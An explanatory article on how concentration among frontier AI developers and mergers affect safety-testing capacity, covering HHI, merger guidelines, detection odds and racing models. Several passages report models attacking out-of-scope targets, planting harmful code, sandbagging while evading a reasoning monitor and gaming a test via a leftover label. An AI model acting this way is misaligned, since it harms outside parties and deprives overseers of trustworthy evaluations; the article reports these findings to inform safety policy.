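# How Concentration Among Frontier AI Developers Affects Total Safety-Testing Capacity

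## The frontier AI market and how its concentration is measured

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Only a handful of companies do this, and they carry out or pay for most of the safety testing of their models. Safety testing means looking for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network), harmful behaviour, and safeguards that fail. The total amount of testing therefore depends partly on how many frontier developers there are and how much each has reason to spend on it.

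When two frontier AI developers merge, one management takes control of two testing teams that previously had separate staff, computing budgets and methods. It might keep both teams and continue the same testing. It might cut one team because both are looking for the same danger. Or it might drop one of the two lines of models, which would leave less to test. In economic models, a merger can either increase or reduce safety effort, and much depends on the kind of market the two companies were in.

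### Who is at the frontier

When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates how much computing power the leading developers use, it compares five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI. All five are American. That is a serviceable list for late 2026, but its edge is blurred. Epoch AI also compiles a Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into one score per model. Here is one recent model from each of nine developers, with scores as they stood in June 2026:

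| Developer | Country | Model | Released in 2026 | Score (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.3 (158.4–170.3) |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | June | 161.0 (158.2–169.2) |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 155.1 (152.5–163.0) |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | April | 154.6 (151.1–162.4) |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | May | 153.2 (150.8–160.4) |
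| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | June | 152.7 (149.0–159.7) |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.4 (148.6–158.0) |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | 149.7 (146.9–156.9) |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | April | 148.9 (146.2–155.3) |

The OpenAI and Anthropic scores were somewhat apart from the other seven that month. Those seven were within about six points of one another, with overlapping intervals, and the Alibaba model scored higher than the xAI model. Counting xAI as a frontier developer but not Alibaba therefore requires a reason other than these scores.

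### Why there are so few

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, describe the economics of "foundation models", their term for large models that others can adapt to many uses. Training such a model costs a great deal upfront, while answering each query costs very little. If training costs F and each answer costs c, the average cost per answer over q answers is F/q + c, which falls towards c as q grows. A training cost of $100 million, roughly the estimate they cite for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, adds ten cents to each answer when spread over a billion answers and a tenth of a cent when spread over a hundred billion. A newcomer therefore needs a huge number of customers before its average cost matches an established firm's.

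A company can also spread the cost of one model across many trades, because the same model, lightly adapted, can plan a holiday and check computer code. Vipra and Korinek conclude that the top of the market tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could serve it more cheaply than several. They add that a single producer would be the efficient arrangement if market power were no concern, because training several large models for the same tasks duplicates the cost. Google merged its two AI laboratories in 2023 mainly to avoid this duplication. It is much harder to say whether duplicate safety tests are wasteful in the way duplicate training runs are.

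Scarce inputs add to the barrier:

- **Chips.** Models improve predictably with the computing power that goes into training, and in 2022 researchers estimated that the largest models' needs doubled about every ten months. One projection that Vipra and Korinek cite had the cost of a single training run passing US GDP by 2036, which is best read as a sign that the trend could not last. Very few firms design and make the chips.
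- **Talent.** The people who know how to build a frontier model mostly work for the companies that have already built one, and a newcomer has to pay them to leave.
- **Data.** Anyone can collect public web text. The large technology companies hold most of the rest: searches, emails, videos, documents.

A senior Google engineer disputed this view in a memo that leaked in May 2023, claiming that neither Google nor OpenAI had any real protection from newcomers because small models trained on the outputs of large ones could nearly match them. In response, Vipra and Korinek cited later research in which these imitations did well on general questions but lacked the range of the originals. They expected a few firms to lead and others to compete intensely just behind them.

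Three years later that looks mostly right. The companies trailing the leaders have similar scores, as shown above, and there are still few companies at the frontier, though the number has not fallen towards one. The paper named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the leaders of 2023, with Meta spending heavily to catch up, and xAI has since joined them on Epoch's list. Vipra and Korinek had allowed for this, writing that a market that might take in much of the economy could be large enough to support several firms despite the cost.

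Investment and computing power from the cloud companies are probably part of the explanation too, and they make the count of five less clear-cut than it looks. According to Vipra and Korinek, in 2023 Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and was its exclusive supplier of cloud computing. Alphabet, Google's parent, had invested in Anthropic, and Google's cloud was Anthropic's preferred supplier. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, held stakes in two smaller developers, Inflection AI and Cohere. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still rent most of their capacity in 2026, from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. Both reportedly want computing power of their own, and according to Epoch AI, Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's own AI chips in 2026. Google also rents computing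 power to Anthropic and competes with it.

Vipra and Korinek worried that investors with stakes of this kind, such as Microsoft and Google, might weaken the priority that OpenAI and Anthropic said they gave to safety. Vipra and Korinek gave no example of this happening.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. For example, four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index ranges from near zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring the shares gives large firms far more weight than small ones.

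If the two smallest firms in the example merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 3,400. A merger of firms with shares a and b replaces a² + b² with (a + b)² in the index, so the index rises by 2ab, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, about 3.3 before this merger and 2.9 after it.

In the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) use this index to review mergers. *Guideline 1* of their 2023 merger guidelines contains the thresholds. The agencies presume that a merger substantially lessens competition if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. They presume the same if the index rises by more than 100 and the merged firm has more than 30 percent of the market. The merger in the example easily meets the 1,800 test but narrowly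 misses the 30 percent test, because the merged firm has exactly 30 percent.

The companies may rebut the presumption with other evidence. The presumption comes from the agencies, not from a statute, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) considered it an open question whether courts would give market structure as much weight as the agencies now do. The 2010 guidelines set a higher threshold, an HHI of 2,500 with a rise of more than 200. The Global Legal Post reports that the second Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines, with stability as a main reason. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats them as current.

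A market of five firms cannot score below 2,000, which is the score when all five have equal shares. If the market consists only of the five American developers, it is therefore already "highly concentrated" by the agencies' definition, and a merger between two firms with just over 7 percent each would raise the presumption.

The index is used to judge competition, though, and does not count safety testers. When a firm with 20 percent of sales buys one with 5 percent, the index rises by 200 points, whether the buyer keeps every tester or dismisses the only team in the industry that was checking for a particular danger. A minority stake, such as a cloud company's stake in a developer, does not change the standard index, even if it gives the two companies reasons to compete less aggressively with each other.

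### Which market?

Everything above took the shares as given. For frontier AI, choosing what to take shares of is most of the problem.

Market concentration is usually measured by revenue, but this is difficult for frontier AI. Vipra and Korinek point out that sales are hard to determine because Microsoft and Google build their models into office software and email. It is unclear how much of an office subscription should count as AI revenue. Vipra and Korinek instead used visits to chatbot websites and company valuations, and found OpenAI clearly ahead in mid-2023.

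Computing power gives a different ranking, which varies with how it is measured. Measured by ownership, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone has about a quarter of the total, equivalent to about five million Nvidia H100 chips, the common unit of comparison. Assuming for illustration that the other four split their 46 percent evenly and that many small holders own the rest, the HHI is roughly 1,150, well under the 1,800 threshold. A market widely criticized as concentrated can therefore score as only moderately concentrated by this measure.

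OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in that count because they own little of the hardware they use. An analyst at Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the use of fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world total if Google's five million is a quarter. Anthropic had significantly less than OpenAI. It is unclear how much of Google's fleet goes to Google DeepMind, since Google also rents capacity to outsiders and uses it for its other services. Use is a better guide to testing capacity than ownership, because a safety team can run tests only on the machines its employer lets it use, whoever owns them.

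Measured concentration also depends on geography. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. A regulator who counts only frontier developers would therefore define an American market of about five firms. Customers who accept last winter's capability can choose from at least nine developers, and nine equal firms would score 1,111 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. There is a safety case for the wider market definition, because a model that trails by seven months can still do harm and still needs testing.

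Where shares are hard to measure, or where a wide gap separates the significant competitors from smaller rivals, the agencies may instead count the significant competitors. This is probably the more honest method for frontier AI, although someone still has to decide which developers are significant.

### Few firms, close rivalry

The leading model can change often even in a concentrated market. GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and between then and June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, by Epoch AI's count. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and no model after GPT-4 led for 100 days.

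Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, however small, and says that several of the leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. It also counts models rather than companies, and the lead changes company much less often than "17 times" suggests. When OpenAI's o1 displaced o1-mini in December 2024, for example, the two models together kept the company in first place for over six months. Based on the release dates and scores in Epoch's data, a succession of OpenAI models also held first place from December 2025 until at least mid-June 2026. The margins are thin, however, and Claude Fable 5 fell short of first place in June by 0.3 of a point, well within the margin of error.

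The frontier has few firms, but they compete strongly. If two of the five merged, the remaining four could compete just as hard. This rivalry directly affects testing, because another month of tests before release would use up more than half of a seven-week lead.

Vipra and Korinek see risks in both competition and concentration. Competitors may skimp on safety research to get a product out, and a small number of developers is easier to monitor. But firms with monopoly profits can afford to build more powerful models sooner and can spend more on lobbying their regulators. Vipra and Korinek do not try to say which effect is larger, and they discuss safety in general without estimating how much testing anyone does.

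### Who does the testing

Developers do most safety testing themselves. Their staff have the earliest access to a model, can examine versions that the public never gets, and can ask for changes before release, but they also work for the company that wants to release the model.

Private outside evaluators, including companies and non-profits such as METR in the United States, test models they did not build. They usually depend on the developer for access before release, and often for computing power or payment. Government institutes, the best known of which is the UK's AI Security Institute, do similar work with public funding. They can draw on knowledge that private firms lack, such as expertise on weapons, but many also need the developer's consent to get access before release.

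Developers could in principle also test one another's models. Vipra and Korinek raised that possibility in 2023, mostly as a warning that companies might agree to evaluate each other leniently. They knew of no case of it.

When two developers merge, their in-house testing teams immediately come under one employer. Private evaluators keep their staff and methods but have one fewer customer, and a government institute has one fewer company to ask for access.

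## What counts as testing capacity, and when a merger reduces it or only moves it

Testing capacity is the amount of safety testing that a developer or an outside evaluator could do with its resources, which may differ from the amount it does. A merged company might keep all the testers and machines of both companies but leave many of them idle. It might also lose a third of its testers and still test each model as thoroughly as before. Someone who says that a merger "reduces safety testing" could mean either case, so it helps to distinguish the resources available for testing from the testing done.

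### What goes into testing

Testing a model takes skilled staff, computing power, access to the model, calendar time and a suite of tests. Staff design the tests, carry some of them out by hand and decide what the results mean. Computing power runs the model under test and the other models that attack it or grade its answers. Calendar time is the period between the first version worth testing and the release.

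A test suite is a set of tasks with a way to score them. Suites become less useful over time because questions can leak into training data, and because a test no longer distinguishes recent models once they all score near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document in which it describes its flagship model and how it tested it, gives examples of suites being replaced. OpenAI retired two sets of cybersecurity tests that had stopped being informative, and it replaced two of its three biological design tests with three new ones. Building tests is therefore work that has to be repeated every year or so.

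*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades the information a developer might give an outside evaluator as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. The minimal level for the model's setup is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and an account of what the model can do, such as which tools it has. The substantial level adds unpublished tool configurations and the settings that control how the model generates text. The minimal level for safeguards is a list of them, while the comprehensive level includes direct use of the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. An in-house tester can in principle get all of this from a colleague.

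More of one input can make up for a shortage of another only up to a point. Ten extra testers don't help to test a safeguard that none of them is allowed to examine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, warns that red teams (groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses) often miss faults, especially when they lack access or resources. If such a team finds no faults, that is weak evidence that the model is safe.

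### What comes out

"Testing" can mean at least four quantities. Total effort is everything that developers and evaluators put into testing. Effort per model is that total divided by the number of models. Coverage is the range of risks and models tested, with duplicate tests counted once. Replication is testing of the same model or claim by a second, independent team.

A merger can affect total testing effort, effort per model, and coverage differently. If the merged company drops one of its two lines of models, total effort may fall while effort per model rises. If it replaces two nearly identical test suites with one, total effort falls but coverage stays the same.

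The testing of Astra included examples of both coverage and replication, which are easy to confuse. OpenAI gave the model 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and it got 55.8 percent right. SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied the questions, ran the same test (known as VCT) on a pre-release version, which scored 57.8 percent. The scores are not strictly comparable because SecureBio left out questions that the model refused to answer, while OpenAI counted them as wrong. The second test still counts as replication because a different team checked the same claim.

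The other case is whether Astra stays within the limits of its task. OpenAI gave it extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a second target nearby that a well-behaved model should leave alone. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4 percent of the time, while Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute then simulated its own hard exercises, in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outsiders, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Astra often reasoned that the setting might be a simulation, so nobody yet knows whether it would do this outside a simulation.

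The institute's test covered a danger that OpenAI's did not. On a list of test titles, the two would still look like duplicates, since both check whether a model attacks targets outside its assignment during a cybersecurity exercise. A manager pruning the list could easily have cut one.

### What developers disclose

To tell how a merger affected testing, an outsider would need to know the inputs before and after it. The 2026 system cards give a lot of detail about some of these inputs and almost none about others.

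Test suites are the best-documented part of testing capacity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, and OpenAI's for Astra both explain what the company's tests of dangerous abilities contain and what score it treats as a warning. Both companies used VCT, three cybersecurity tests (ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench), and a test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics in which the model predicts whether altered virus shells will assemble.

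Using the same test suite does not make two companies' results comparable. On the virus-shell test, OpenAI's models got 5,000 labelled examples and Anthropic's got none, and the companies scored the answers with different formulas. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's warning threshold is 31 percent, roughly an 80th-percentile expert's score, while Anthropic's is the expert average of 22.1 percent.

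Both companies also disclose a fair amount about which model versions testers had. Anthropic notes when it used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks safeguards, and OpenAI lists the versions SecureBio received.

Anthropic reports only part of the computing power used in its biological testing. For the virus-shell test, it gave each attempt one H100 chip, two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and up to 24 hours. Eight attempts under each of five conditions used at most 960 chip-hours per model. A thousand chips supply slightly more than that in an hour. The figure excludes the computing needed to run Opus 5 itself. Even so, a frontier developer seems unlikely to run short of chips for tests of this kind.

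There are calendar-time figures for single tests and for some outside evaluators. Developers are also short of time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, has a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure".

The cards report staff numbers least of all. The people they count are mostly outside experts whose scores are used for comparison, such as the 36 virologists behind the VCT average or the 57 people who had attempted another of Dyno's tests. For GPT-5.5, an earlier model, OpenAI mentions nearly 200 early-access partners, but they gave feedback on real uses, so the figure is not a count of safety testers. In the parts of the Astra card on alignment and dangerous capabilities, OpenAI does not say how many employees did the work.

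Some tests never appear in public. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know how their models did on internal evaluations but leave much of this undisclosed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting tests, asks for some of the missing information: which version the testers ran, when they ran it, who saw the results at each stage, and whether any evaluations went unreported. Currently, a reader who compared two companies' cards from before a merger with the merged company's card could count the published tests but could not tell whether half the testers had left.

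The companies' own commitments emphasize replication less than publication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's then-current policy 90 percent for sharing results with the relevant parties. It gave the policy 50 percent for third-party replication, because Anthropic promised to publish material but did not require anyone outside the company to repeat the tests.

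### Where the testing goes after a merger

A frontier developer that buys a smaller rival with thirty safety testers may cut their work without replacing it. If it keeps selling the rival's models, those models get less testing than before.

A merger may instead move testing work elsewhere, as when testers leave to join another developer, an outside evaluator or a government institute. The number of testers in the field then stays the same, but they lose the access they had at their old employer. An employee may be able to read a model's full reasoning every working day, whereas Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. Testers who move from a developer to an outside evaluator can therefore probably do less.

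A merger can also increase test coverage without changing total effort. If the two teams were building the same tests, the buyer can keep one set and move the freed staff to dangers that neither team had time to test for.

The buyer may also move the testers to product engineering, or the testers may leave AI altogether. In both cases, safety testing loses their skills without an announced cut. If they stay with the company, the loss will not appear in its total headcount.

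The buyer's testing staff could fall by thirty under most of these outcomes. To tell them apart, someone has to find out where the people went and which tests the merged company runs on which models.

### A worked example

Suppose a test suite costs 10 units to build and 1 unit to run on each model. Two developers have four models each. Each developer builds its own suite and runs it on all four of its models, spending 10 + 4 = 14 units, so together they spend 28. They then merge, drop three of the eight models and keep one suite. The merged company spends 10 + 5 = 15 units, and each of the five remaining models still gets the full suite.

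Of the 13 saved, 10 comes from building one suite instead of two, and 3 from not having to test models that no longer exist. Someone who tracked only spending would report that testing had fallen by 46 percent, although no surviving model gets fewer tests. The company can now spend the 13 on a second, different suite and run it on three of its five models, or spend it on something other than testing, such as advertising.

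This version assumes that the two suites were identical, which makes the merger look too favorable. In another version, each suite has ten tests, seven of which are the same in both. Each test still costs 1 to build and 0.1 per model to run, so the totals before the merger do not change. The industry in this version has 13 distinct tests before the merger, but each model undergoes only the ten that its own developer built.

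| | Total spending | Spending per model | Distinct tests in use | Tests each model faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, eight models | 28 | 3.5 | 13 | 10 |
| Merged, five models, one suite kept | 15 | 3.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Merged, five models, suites combined | 19.5 | 3.9 | 13 | 13 |
| Merged, suites combined, five new tests added | 27 | 5.4 | 18 | 18 |

If the merged company keeps only one suite, nobody runs the other suite's three special tests, and coverage falls. If it combines the suites, it still saves 8.5, and each model faces three more tests than before the merger. Spending most of that saving on new tests returns the total to 27 and raises the number of tests per model to 18. The merger is the same in all three rows, so the outcome depends on what management does with the overlap and the savings.

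It is hard to tell from published documents how much developers' testing overlaps, but the test suites that Anthropic and OpenAI both use are a reason to expect only modest savings from a merger. Outsiders supply these suites to several developers, so the cost of building them is already spread across the industry, and a merger would not reduce it further. The savings would have to come from tests that companies build for themselves, such as the one OpenAI made from software flaws that became known only after Astra's training data ended.

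Tests of this sort work best unpublished, because a published test can end up in training data. This gives separate companies a reason not to share their tests with each other. A merger removes that reason, since colleagues can share a test without publishing it. A trusted supplier can do much the same. Dyno, for example, lets both companies use its unpublished virus data.

Developers also don't run the full suite on every model. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic gave Opus 5 only automated tests. It skipped expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves what people can do, because it judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model it already had. OpenAI took a similar shortcut by applying most of GPT-5.5's safety results to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computing power for each answer.

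If developers keep excusing all but their strongest models from trials with human participants, a merger could reduce this testing, the most expensive kind, even if no one decides to cut it. Two separate companies each have reason to run these trials on their own strongest model. After a merger, only one of those models would be the company's strongest, and the other would be excused.

Whether that is a loss depends on the type of risk. A model that is weaker at biology than one already tested probably adds little biological risk, as Anthropic argues. The argument is less convincing for a model that another company trained with different methods and safeguards, because a less capable model can still behave worse.

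Automated scores can also rank two models in the wrong order. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on most of the automated biology tests, and sometimes better. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 produced all 30. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts, producing 17 in one and none in the other. The experiment was very small, but it supported Anthropic's view that Opus 5 was the weaker model, which a company could not have learned from the automated scores alone.

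### What another team is worth

If a merger ends up with one team where there were two, some faults may go unfound. A simple model gives an idea of how many. Let each team find a given fault with probability p, and let the teams succeed or fail independently. All n teams miss the fault with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each team independently has a 0.40 chance of finding a fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 0.64 with two teams and 0.78 with three. A merger that turns three teams into two therefore lowers the chance of detection by about 14 percentage points, if the merged team is no better than either original team. If the two original teams keep working separately under one employer, each with its own methods, the chance stays at 0.78.

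Independence is a generous assumption. Teams that read the same papers and use the same suites will tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 40 percent of faults lie in a blind spot common to every team, and that each team still finds 40 percent of all faults. It must then be finding two-thirds of the faults outside the blind spot, because 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3. Three teams together find

0.6 × (1 − (1/3)³) = 0.58

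of all faults, well short of 0.78, and no number of further teams can get past 0.60. Two teams already manage 0.53. The merger that cost 14 points under independence now costs about 4.

So the more alike the teams are, the less a merger reduces detection, and the less having separate teams added in the first place. The 40 percent figure is invented, and there is little direct evidence on how much testing teams' blind spots overlap. Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and so may share weaknesses. This bears on testers mainly where models do the testing. Bengio and colleagues also cite research showing that a red team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model all affect what the team finds. This suggests that two teams would not find quite the same faults.

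A model that hides what it can do may be a blind spot shared by many testing teams. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A program that monitored the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not reported Astra doing this without being told to. But if a future model did, ten teams that all relied on reading its reasoning would catch little more than one team would.

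The formula also describes several teams testing the same model, but each developer mostly tests its own. With three developers and three models, one in-house team looks for a fault in each model, and its chance of finding the fault is 0.40 however many rivals the developer has. A merger between the other two developers would not change that chance.

Separate teams can help each other only if they share access to models, methods or findings. An outside evaluator may test a model that its developer has also tested. Developers may share improvements to their methods. For example, OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, did not reliably identify which flaw had caused a failure, so OpenAI wrote an improvement and reported it to the test's maintainer. Developers may also share findings about a fault their models have in common, such as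 a wording that gets past the safeguards of all three. If whoever finds that wording tells the others, all three can fix the fault with probability 0.78, compared with 0.40 for each developer without sharing.

The effect of a merger therefore depends on how developers behaved before it. If they shared findings freely, merging two of the three teams into one lowers the chance from 0.78 to 0.64. If they kept findings to themselves, a merger can help, because two teams that had never seen each other's models can now both test everything the merged company makes. For those models, the chance rises from 0.40 to 0.64. This replication happens only if the company pays both teams to examine the same models separately, which a manager looking for savings would be quick to call duplication.

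### When AI agents run the tests

So far "team" has meant a group of people, but other models did much of the testing of Astra. OpenAI used automated attackers to write prompts that might get past Astra's safeguards. It also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model, while another model simulated the software tools and a monitoring program flagged bad behaviour. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, other models simulated every tool. In a testing period of three days, Apollo ran a single scenario 10,000 times, along with 20,000 control runs.

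If a merged company dismisses half of its testers and doubles the computing power available to the rest, its capacity has halved as measured by staff but may have doubled as measured by the number of tests it can run. Computing power is the better measure for automated testing, but it has to be adjusted for efficiency. Astra, for example, solved one set of reverse-engineering problems with about a quarter of the output tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol used. Such gains let the same chips run more tests each year, so a merged company could shrink its testing budget and still run as many tests as before.

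Counting runs is also an imperfect measure of testing capacity, because a run can be worthless. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because its time was short and partly because Astra's reasoning so often stated that the model was being tested. More chips would not have changed that conclusion.

People also catch errors that machines miss. OpenAI had Astra try to break into a widely used web browser with the help of up to 64 subordinate agents, and it succeeded after 29 hours. Human experts then found that the copy of the browser lacked some of the real product's protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to break into the official release. In one of the biology tests, transcripts showed that some versions of the model had used a label the test's designers left in the software to work out how many correct answers to expect.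 Testing capacity therefore includes the number of people who can notice such problems, which computing power does not measure.

Automated testers make the problem of blind spots worse. A thousand copies of one attacking model will tend to miss the same faults, so in the detection formula they count as closer to one team than to a thousand. OpenAI partly guards against this by testing Astra with attackers it kept out of the model's training. Two developers that each build attackers and graders from their own models provide two kinds of tester, unless the models have converged, as Bengio and colleagues suspect. If the developers merge and use only one family of models for testing, they lose one kind, and the loss won't appear in the merged company's staff numbers or computing budget.

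## Racing models: why fewer rivals may leave more for safety

A developer with fewer rivals may lose less by testing for another month before release, and so be more willing to do it. Several researchers have modeled this argument as a race. Most of their models represent either a developer's overall safety effort, of which testing is only one part, or simply how fast it works. A model in which mergers make developers more careful therefore does not necessarily show that they test more.

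### The leader's safety depends on its lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team.

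A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds a rival winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ, which gives the runner-up a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

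s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if its lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity doubles its safety to 0.4.

If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, n teams divide that range into n + 1 pieces that are, on average, equal in length. The leader's lead is one of those pieces, so the average lead is 1/(n + 1). With enmity of 1, expected safety is also 1/(n + 1), which matches the general formula that Armstrong and his colleagues derive. Expected safety is 0.17 with five teams, 0.20 with four, 0.25 with three and 0.33 with two. A lone team has no rivals and chooses complete safety. Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that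 the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge.

It matters a great deal which teams merge, though. Put five teams at their average positions, one-sixth apart, so that the leader's safety is 1/6. If the leader absorbs the runner-up and gains no capability from it, its lead doubles and its safety rises to 1/3. If the two weakest teams merge and stay behind the runner-up, nothing changes. If the second and third teams pool their talent and close half the gap, the leader's safety falls to 1/12. The average improvement from five teams to four hides all this. When one of the five disappears at random, safety improves only if it was the runner-up:

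1/5 × 1/3 + 4/5 × 1/6 = 1/5.

A merger between the two leading teams improves safety the most here, and it would usually also raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index the most.

The result also depends on what the teams know. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, so that capability matters much more than caution to who wins. If the teams can see one another's capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from about 10 percent to 22 percent. If each team knows only its own capability, the same change lowers the risk from 3.0 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Frontier developers are somewhere in between. They can look up the benchmark scores of a rival's released models but have to guess about the unreleased ones.

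This model represents safety as a single number, and the only downside of raising it is lost speed. A rise from 0.17 to 0.20 could come from running more tests or from running the same tests on a less ambitious system. Teams also can't learn from one another's tests, so the model leaves out the duplicated testing and the independent checks that a merger might eliminate.

A pledge to share profits could also relax such a race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every team to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then hurts less, because some of the prize goes to causes that the loser also values, so the pledge works like a cut in enmity. By the paper's formula, if teams pledge half the prize and regard the donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. With five teams, expected safety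 rises from 0.17 to 0.27. Merging the five teams into three would raise it only to 0.25. But the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, which may be harder to arrange than a merger between two of them.

### Whether rivals would accept very low safety

In the unpublished article *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up in an equilibrium with very low safety, because every party has better alternatives. For example, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

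The numbers in Armstrong's model support him on the alternatives. Two evenly matched teams have a lead of zero between them, so the winner takes no precautions, disaster is certain and both get nothing. If they instead toss a coin and the loser withdraws, the remaining team chooses complete safety. Each can expect

½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − e) = 1 − e/2,

which is at least one half even if they loathe each other.

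Zero safety is still an equilibrium in the game that Armstrong and his co-authors set up. A team that raises its safety alone loses the race to its reckless rival, and the disaster happens anyway. Ord's alternatives need an enforceable agreement, and the disagreement is over whether anyone could enforce one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted in 2024 that states could. In a passage that appears in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, he wrote that arms control would be extremely unstable in a tight race because breaking out is too easy.

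Companies in one country can make binding agreements more easily than states can, because courts can enforce their contracts. A merger goes further by putting both teams under one management, so there is no separate company left to break the agreement. But if Ord is right that companies can make enforceable agreements without merging, a merger improves safety less than the racing models imply.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

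*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays arrival. This is closer to how testing works than Armstrong's single number is, because testers and computing power cost money that could go to training instead.

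Their result is that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed and makes disaster more likely once AGI arrives. A much simpler game than theirs shows how this can happen. Let n firms share a pool of size 1, and let X be the part that the whole industry spends on speed. A firm that spends x on speed finishes first with probability x/X. The probability of avoiding disaster is 1 − X, the part of the pool that goes to safety. If only a win without a disaster is worth anything, the firm's expected payoff is

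(x/X)(1 − X) = x/X − x.

If a firm spends x on speed and all firms together spend X, one more unit of the firm's spending raises the x/X term by (X − x)/X² and costs 1. The firm increases x until the two are equal. Because the firms are identical, each spends x = X/n, so X = 1 − 1/n. The remaining 1/n of the pool goes to safety, which is a fifth with five firms, a quarter with four, and a half with two.

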